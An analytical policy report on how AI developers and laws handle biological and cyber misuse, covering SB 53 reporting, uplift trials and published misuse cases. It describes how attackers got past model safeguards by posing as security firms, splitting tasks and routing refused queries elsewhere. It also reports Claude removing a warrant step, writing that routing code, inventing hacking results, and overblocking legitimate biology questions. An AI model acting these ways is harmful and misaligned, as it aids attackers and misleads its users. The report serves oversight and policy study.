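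The small attack is the hardest case under SB 53. A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk materialises only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or the damage passes $1 billion. The structure of the law supports this reading, since the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control require only "death or bodily injury", and the Legislature could have used the same words here. But this clause requires only "harm" and specifies no amount. If the man's pathogen could easily have killed hundreds, one could argue that a catastrophic risk did materialise and that the city was lucky. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. The developer's reading is probably correct, but a sensible company would report the attack anyway.

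A developer might also deny that its model gave "expert-level assistance". Help with a failed culture could be ordinary laboratory troubleshooting or advice only a specialist could give. The same distinction makes OpenAI's capability tiers hard to apply.

If the man had stolen the weights and run the model himself, an attack with the same pathogen and victims would almost certainly be reportable, because the theft would have resulted in death. Treating the two cases differently makes some sense if the aim is to learn about security failures, but very little if it is to learn about biological attacks.

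The cyberattack does twice the damage that SB 53 requires, but the criminal's involvement probably keeps it outside the law. The clause on cyberattacks covers only a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the criminal had typed one instruction in the morning and returned that evening to find the damage done, the attack might well count. Many uses fall between these two cases, and the developer may not be able to tell how closely a customer was watching the model. The clause on biological weapons has no such condition, so the man's constant supervision of his cultures would make no difference. The EU's definition doesn't depend on human oversight either, and if the attack disrupted critical infrastructure, the developer would have only two days to report it.

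The EU code's rule on serious cybersecurity breaches does not seem to cover the harmless jailbreak, because the man talked a model out of refusing him rather than breaking into the company's systems. His attempt also caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. The model's deception caused none of those harms either, though it could become a breach if the model also copied its own weights to an outside server.

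California law therefore counts near misses as incidents when a model deceives its developer, but not when a person misuses a model. An earlier version of the bill came closer to also counting near misses that involve stolen weights or loss of control. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments limited the clauses on both to cases that result in death or bodily injury.

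### Should near misses in misuse count?

The main argument for reporting near misses is that they show a control has failed, and SB 53 already applies this reasoning to models that deceive their developers. Developers must report such deception even if no one has died. A jailbreak that gives someone expert help with a pathogen also shows that a control has failed. Even if that person abandons the attack, the next person to use the jailbreak may be more determined.

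After one developer closes his account, he could also try the same jailbreak at a second and a third, and each would see only the attempts on its own models. An authority that received reports from all of them could connect the attempts. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI can share vulnerabilities and threats, including biological ones, under a Frontier Model Forum agreement. But the Future of Life Institute found the details of the agreement's use unclear, and found no public sign that xAI systematically shared such information with other companies.

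*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the European Commission's concern that the early signs of a serious incident are often scattered and easily lost by the time a provider learns of the incident. Biological attacks are also rare, so a regulator that hears only about completed ones will learn very little about how they begin.

The strongest objection is the number of false alarms. Suppose people have 500 million conversations with a model in a week, and ten of those are with people who want to build a biological weapon. A classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000. It would still flag about 5,000 harmless conversations, so about one alarm in 560 would be real. These numbers are invented, but any search for something so rare has the same difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers could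 face more data than they could handle, and an agency receiving reports from every developer would face still more.

Most of the people behind those false alarms would be students, novelists or technicians. Reviewers could clear many of them, but a company afraid of a penalty would probably report anyone it was unsure about. Governments could also abuse such a duty by extending it from people who ask about pathogens to people who ask about politics. The Future of Life Institute notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report users' misuse to the authorities. Those rules mainly concern unlawful content.

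Incident reports could be dangerous, because a good description of a jailbreak also explains how to repeat it. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but officials may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. A duty to report that begins when a company discovers an incident could also reward companies that don't look for incidents, since a developer with poor monitoring would have little to report and might appear safer than its rivals. The existing clause on deception has the same weakness. In the EU, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should help, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

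These are good reasons not to require a report on every blocked request, but they are much less persuasive against reporting a jailbreak that worked. A rule modelled on SB 53's deception clause could apply when a user gets past a developer's safeguards, outside a test, and obtains expert-level help with one of the weapons the law already lists. These cases should be far rarer than blocked requests, and each would involve a failed safeguard. The rule could exempt outsiders paid by developers to find jailbreaks, and companies could report blocked requests as totals, without names.

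Anthropic has proposed something similar for theft but not for misuse by customers. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, recommends that developers report any theft of a model's weights within 15 days of reasonably believing it happened, whether or not it injures anyone (Anthropic, 2026). For misuse by customers, the framework keeps SB 53's requirement that a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view in May 2025 that universal jailbreaks were a more likely danger than theft. If that view is right, the government has at least as much reason to hear about jailbreaks as about theft.

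The authorities could learn of some near misses under current law. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell California's Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from such a risk. An employee whose company refused to fix a serious jailbreak might qualify. In New York, the office that will administer the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use that power to require reports of successful jailbreaks, although a developer might argue in court that only the legislature can widen the definition of an incident.

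## Experiments on biological help

In the largest randomised laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices with biology, 5.2% of the people who had models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not significant, but the trial was too small to exclude even a doubling of the success rate. Before these results appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had put stronger safeguards on their best models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

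### Four ways to test for uplift

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A dangerous model ought to pass a rule-out test, so a poor score shows that the model is below a threshold. A rule-in test is more demanding, and a model that passes it has probably crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

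| Design | What happens | What it can show about a malicious actor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | The model answers questions about virology or laboratory methods | Whether the model has knowledge he would need | Whether he would ask the right questions, spot a wrong answer or have the manual skill |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists play the attacker for hours or days | Which steps the model helps with, and where its errors would stop him | How a novice would fare, since experts know what to ask |
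| Planning trial | One group drafts a plan with a model, another with only the internet | Whether the model improves his plan on paper | Whether he could carry out the plan |
| Laboratory trial | Two groups do harmless laboratory work, one of them with a model | Whether advice turns into results at the bench | Whether he could get materials, avoid notice and keep going for years |

Knowledge tests become obsolete fastest. Human experts averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory problems written by the biosecurity group SecureBio. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier and weaker model than Opus 4, had already scored higher, so the test could no longer help rule out dangerous capabilities in newer models.

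Developers often run these experiments on versions of a model that rarely refuse, so the results better reflect the help available to someone who has stolen the model or has a good jailbreak than what an ordinary customer would get.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using such models before being assigned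 to a group.

The five tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The trial's preregistered main measure was the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so, and five without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with models reducing the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

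Participants with models did better than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but this was one of many comparisons, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

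Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The group with models was ahead on 21 of them. Models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, even when they did not finish.

### Why a null result can hide uplift

A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely when models make no difference. A result that isn't significant can mean that the models made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, four in one group and five in the other, so it is hard to learn much from comparing the groups.

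The researchers had expected far more participants to finish, 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group. Given the success rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

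Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. This is weaker evidence than a planned test would give, because the researchers chose the method after the trial and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. It is still the best single estimate available. By this estimate, modest help is more likely than none, and a fivefold gain is very unlikely for novices like these using models from 2025.

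The gain was much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve without a laboratory, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models of roughly the same generation were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had attempted.

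The gap between 1.4 and 4.16 arises partly because more than half of Hong's internet group managed to grow cells. Even if everyone in the other group had succeeded, their success rate would have been only 1.8 times as high. The gap surely also reflects a real difference. In the laboratory, models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and the participants were poorly placed to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe.

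The man with the grudge, who has a science degree and failing cultures, resembles these participants in some ways. Models helped most with the task closest to his problem. Unlike them, he would have to supply his own laboratory, but he could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI acted in 2025

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory experiment the company had run in 2024. It involved eight people and fairly basic methods, and Anthropic saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without a model, which made Anthropic doubt that practical know-how was as strong a barrier as many people believed. The company then helped pay, through the Frontier Model Forum, for a larger study that the non-profit Sentinel Bio also sponsored. This was almost certainly Hong's trial,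 which had the same two sponsors.

The evidence behind Anthropic's stronger safeguards came from a planning exercise. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only average.

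Anthropic had judged that a gain of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a gain of five times or more would add significant risk. By this measure, Opus 4's risk was acceptable. But the groups were so small that each average had an uncertainty of 13 percentage points either way, so the margin meant little. If the internet group's true score was 20% rather than 25%, the gain would be more than three times.

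No model could have reached the upper threshold, a fivefold gain, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect plan would have been only a fourfold gain. Anthropic gives an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible gain was 75 points. The trial could help show that a model had not crossed the threshold, but it could hardly have shown that one had.

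Other tests were more worrying. Anthropic had Opus 4 work through two long virology tasks, and it scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as grounds to rule out danger and a score above 80% as grounds to rule it in. Deloitte's specialists spent three days acting as attackers and reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found that the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers, and every participant in the planning trial made at least one such error.

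Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the lower CBRN threshold for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, and released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it was still working out whether Opus 4 needed these protections and might switch them off if it did not.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use other tools. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the model High in biology as a precaution, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold and that several small improvements could together push a model past it.

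The test results were mixed. No model matched the experts' agreed answers on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, and the agent did worse than the median scientist at fixing faulty protocols. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards and thought it would most help people with laboratory experience. It still got details wrong, and those errors could waste months of a semi-experienced attacker's work and thousands of dollars. The specialists saw a resourceful, persistent novice as the real threat.

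OpenAI's list of biological tests did not include a trial comparing people with and without the model. Of the seven developers the Future of Life Institute surveyed in July 2025 for its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported such a trial. OpenAI repeated the precautionary rating, in much the same words, in its *GPT-5* system card.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

Both companies followed the rule that stronger safeguards start when the developer can no longer show that a model is below a threshold. Waiting for proof that a model has crossed the threshold would be slow. Participants in Hong's trial finished in August 2025, but the results came out in February 2026, when the models they had used were no longer the newest.

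*Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praises OpenAI's decision as the kind of precaution that other developers should copy. The rule also changes how a developer has to argue that a system is safe. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that OpenAI was relying on its safeguards for this argument for the first time, when before it could argue that the system lacked dangerous abilities.

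A false alarm under this rule puts safeguards on a model that doesn't need them. This mainly hurts people like the vaccine laboratory's staff, who ask reasonable questions and get refusals. Anthropic accepted in 2025 that its classifiers would inevitably block some legitimate work and add moderately to its computing costs. A year later, thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards on Anthropic's strongest public model sent a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to a weaker model. If these safeguards slow vaccine research, they also harm biosecurity.

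A miss means releasing a dangerous model without the stronger safeguards, which could be far more expensive than a false alarm. As an invented example, suppose a developer sees a one-in-five chance that its model is over the threshold. If it is, releasing it without the safeguards adds a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, and the safeguards would prevent half of such attacks. They would avert an expected loss of $100 million (0.2 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $1 trillion), so they would be worth having if they cost less than that. If the added chance of an attack is one in 100,000, they would avert only $1 million. The value of the safeguards therefore depends heavily on how many people would attempt an attack.

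The rule can still miss a dangerous model if testers fail to draw out its full abilities. The model might then do badly on a rule-out test, and the developer would release it with ordinary protections. Safeguards can also fail once they are in place. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. Most of them used models released before the 2025 activations, and only 11% used Opus 4, so the result is limited evidence about the safeguards activated that year.

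The rule also gives developers little reason to find out whether the safeguards are needed. Once the safeguards are on, a trial proving they were necessary would change nothing, and a trial proving they were unnecessary would have to be large and expensive. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place. More than a year after first activating the safeguards, it still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether its models pass the lower threshold.

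### The judgements of 2026

Anthropic now calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. In 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 (June), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Treating them as having reached CB-1 is still a precaution, not a finding that they would help a novice succeed.

In the June system card, Anthropic called the second judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. The company thought the model was too weak at open-ended ideas, and at recovering from serious mistakes, to replace most world-class specialists. But it thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially raise their chances of success.

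Some of the evidence came from new trials with people. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of AI models, planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Seven chemists with the model did better than three with only the internet. Anthropic describes no internet-only group for the biological teams, so the uplift those teams reported is an impression rather than a measured difference.

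The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but the graders could not reliably tell which work was theirs.

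These experiments tested planning and design. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models on a scale close to Hong's, so the best evidence about laboratory work comes from models that are now more than a year old.

Anthropic applied the "cannot rule out" rule less strictly to CB-2 than it had to the lower threshold in 2025. It said Mythos 5 might already replace world-class experts in a few areas, which suggests that it could not confidently rule out CB-2, but it recorded the threshold as not crossed. It still took some of the precautions by restricting advanced biology on Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model, and giving only vetted users access to the model's full abilities. It did the same for the next version. These restrictions matter more than the label, but a company can withdraw them more easily if it treats them as voluntary.

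### Skilled attackers

Trials with students may reveal little about a capable attacker. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for help. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so more skilled users would presumably have got more help from them. Newer models and laboratory automation could further widen the gap between these results and what a capable attacker could do, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading their results as a worst case.

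In Hong's trial, however, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Participants also did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory, combine the separate tasks into one project or hide what they were doing, as an attacker would. The trial probably understates how much a model helps a skilled user and overstates how close a novice would come to a weapon.

Anthropic's 2026 results suggest that the objection is right about experts. The more expertise its chemists had, the more they got from Mythos 5. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward. A novice can fail because of a wrong figure that a trained biologist would quickly correct. Trials of novices therefore help estimate how many new people could become dangerous, but they could miss a large gain for the few who already are.

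### Developers who grade their own tests

Developers also choose the tests, set the pass marks and interpret the results. Anthropic reasonably keeps some sensitive biological results private, but this prevents outsiders from checking them. The rewording of CB-2 in May 2026 shows why this matters. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. A month later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 could probably help well-resourced expert teams but could not replace the best specialists. The model might well have crossed the earlier threshold.

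Outsiders have had limited access to the evidence. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an independent assessment, supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it criticises the company for relying on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts and for not asking a third party to check the chemical and biological findings before release. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third scored it zero. The reviewers estimate that, in one automated test, the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

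More formal tests would not easily solve this, because models keep passing them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same system card, says the CB-2 tests have drifted towards "vibe checks" for that reason. Anthropic plans to drop one automated biology test because its grading could pass unworkable designs and reject some workable ones.

Some self-graded results are more credible than others. A developer has commercial reasons to find its models safe, so the precautionary decisions of 2025, which added costs and annoyed customers, are fairly credible. The finding that a model falls short of CB-2 deserves more suspicion because it is the answer the company would prefer. Hong's trial is more independent than either. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it and had a seat on its advisory board, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance, kept the assessors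 blind to the groups and gave the funders no authority over the design.

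## What monitoring of deployed models shows

Developers have published dozens of cases of people misusing their models, mostly for hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda. Only five appear to concern biology, all from Anthropic, which does not claim that anyone involved meant to cause harm. When developers find misuse they usually close the accounts, but determined users often come back. Whether the police hear about a dangerous user depends largely on the company. In 2025 OpenAI decided not to report a user who killed eight people the following February.

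### From a flag to a ban

A case usually starts when a classifier flags a conversation or an investigator searches for a particular kind of misuse. Both methods helped Anthropic find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Staff then review the user's activity. At OpenAI, a reviewer who sees an imminent threat to other people can report the user to the police, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

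The standard penalty is a ban. Users can appeal, and under OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company reverses its decision if the appeal succeeds.

Investigators also look for other accounts belonging to the same people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian group that used Claude to build software for armed drones. Anthropic traced nine accounts to the group. The group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who saw only those eight would have found nothing wrong.

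The company then decides whom to tell. In one case, a studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic gave details to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, but did not report warning the 25,000 people. In another case, it told government authorities about an Iran-linked user who was compiling handbooks for targeting US naval forces.

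Companies publish cases as the last step, often months later, and they choose which ones to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

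The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for what Anthropic estimates was 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude surveyed the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

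The group got past Claude's training by pretending to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic noticed the activity only because it went on for so long, and doesn't say how long it had lasted by then.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Banning them immediately protected potential victims sooner but may have alerted the hackers. The company notified the authorities, industry partners and, "where appropriate", the affected organisations. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It published its findings in November, about two months after it detected the campaign.

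Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic names no victims, doesn't set out its evidence that the Chinese state was involved, and includes none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or file names, that would help other defenders recognise the same attackers. Anthropic based the 80 to 90% figure on the volume and speed of activity, some of which was useless, so Claude may have contributed less than that to the attacks' success. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

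People raised similar doubts about Anthropic's next threat report, published in September 2026. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". This criticism fits the 2025 report better, because the newer one lists web domains, malware names and other traces for several cases, although it withholds most identifying details about the biological cases.

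### What a ban leaves behind

Banning accounts can interrupt an operation without undoing what it has already achieved. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

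A consultant in Mali used a single Claude subscription to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. At the operator's request, Claude removed a step that required a warrant. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further development but not the surveillance.

Users can still get around safeguards by splitting a harmful project into smaller parts. An Iranian user asked Claude for help with malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when he spread the work across smaller sessions.

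OpenAI's cases show that much of a misuse campaign can happen outside the model. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese law enforcement official who used ChatGPT as a kind of diary of a campaign against dissidents abroad. Its investigators matched his entries to real events, including false rumours of a dissident's death (Lyngaas, 2026, *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT*). ChatGPT refused to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, but hashtags attacking her appeared anyway, so the refusal doesn't seem to have protected her.

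OpenAI also tries to measure the effect of what it finds. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably originating in China, that the company banned. One group posed as Americans angry about data centres' effect on electricity prices. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI gave the activity the lowest rating on a scale of how far such campaigns spread.

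OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn different conclusions about how much AI helps attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI thought attackers were using AI to speed up old methods, not gaining new offensive abilities. Anthropic published its more alarming account of GTG-1002 a month later, and in 2026 it reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because GTG-1002 relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and old methods can be much more dangerous when one person can use them against 30 organisations at once.

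Google has published less detail about individual cases. Its January 2025 report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, covered deception, persuasion and cyber operations, according to the Future of Life Institute. In 2026 Google published a tracker of attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its abuse-detection systems flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

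Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, gives OpenAI's threshold as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", which OpenAI said her activity had not met. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police later confirmed that the company had contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

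Despite the ban, Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT through a second account, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to the Canadian government (O’Leary, 2026). OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police had made her name public.

O'Leary also wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases, and that the company may now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time. OpenAI promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular reviews of how sensitive its automated flags should be. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

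OpenAI had started revising those criteria "several months" before the letter, which probably means before the shooting. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of earlier bans under the new criteria. Such a review might have turned up Van Rootselaar's account while she was still alive, though nobody can know whether the police would have stopped her. This precaution would also take little work, because the company has already identified these users.

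OpenAI now refers many more people to the police. Before the changes, it typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, another summary of the Journal's reporting. In the third quarter of 2026, it made more than 200 referrals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). If the two figures count the same thing, the rate has risen more than 25-fold. But OpenAI provided no baseline, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It also provided no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people it referred were dangerous.

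In October 2026, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would give fewer details about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and would be more careful with anyone whose recent chats showed signs of possible violence. By then, victims' families had filed seven lawsuits against the company over Tumbler Ridge, and eight US states had sued it that month over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

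### The privacy argument

The case for a high threshold for reporting users to the police is stronger than it seems after a massacre. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff met to review about ten cases and agree on criteria for telling the police. Investigators wanted to report far more users. According to Mint, the legal team argued for more privacy, in line with views Sam Altman had expressed internally. The company worried that reporting too many people would itself cause harm, for example when police arrive unannounced at a young person's home.

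A case from Texas shows how hard it is to decide which users to report to the police. A teenager spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school with ChatGPT, and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI didn't report him, and the employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since. Judging by his chats, he looked at least as dangerous as Van Rootselaar. Any rule strict enough to catch her would also get many people who would never hurt anyone reported to the police.

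Some of those people might be better off talking to a chatbot that can direct them to help than keeping their thoughts to themselves. If they expect ChatGPT to report them, they may say nothing, or switch to an open model that no company monitors. Still, a gun, a school map and a detailed fantasy are about as much warning as a company could get, and most parents at that school would surely have wanted the police to know.

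OpenAI's old threshold combined two tests: whether there was credible evidence that a user was serious, and whether violence was imminent. Privacy is a good reason for the first test but a much weaker reason for the second, because by the time the company bans a user, its staff have already read the messages.

Waiting until violence is imminent is especially risky with biological weapons, which take a long time to make. The man with the grudge could be entirely serious but months away from having anything to release, and so fall short of OpenAI's old threshold. The new criteria are better because they no longer require him to reveal his target or timing, but O'Leary's letter still refers to a potential risk of "imminent violence". For biological weapons, it would make more sense to ask whether he is serious and making progress.

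### Five biological cases

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. The five cases Anthropic published all involve working scientists.

| Research | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Editing of later research documents | Blocked help with a grant application | Banned the accounts, helped take down relay networks, told other AI companies and governments |
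| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models | Banned the account |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A complete grant application, in about an hour | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus | Banned the account |
| An atlas of venom toxins and a system for optimising them | Help building both | Mostly allowed it | Banned the account for evading regional restrictions |
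| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Design work, and progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague | Mostly allowed it | Banned two accounts for breaking the same regional rules |

All of this research could serve medicine as well as weapons. Anthropic was suspicious of the chikungunya project partly because a military institute was to do the work. In every case, it suspected a link to a government or military, or deliberate concealment of the user's location and identity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*. But Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. They deliberately broke its rules, but that alone does not show deliberate misuse in the sense of using a model to cause harm. The published record therefore contains several worrying cases but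 no confirmed case of such misuse.

In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's stated reason for the bans was the users' location, not their research. A scientist doing identical work in a country that Anthropic serves would not have broken the regional rule, and neither would the man with the grudge if he lived in such a country.

The chikungunya case also shows that banning accounts may achieve little. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. He later modified the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this after being told that the change would reduce unnecessary refusals.

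Some news coverage made Anthropic's findings sound worse than they were. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity.

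### Why there may be no other cases

OpenAI's June 2026 report includes no biological cases, and the summary of its February report mentions only scams and covert influence operations. None of the developer reports described here includes anyone like the man with the grudge.

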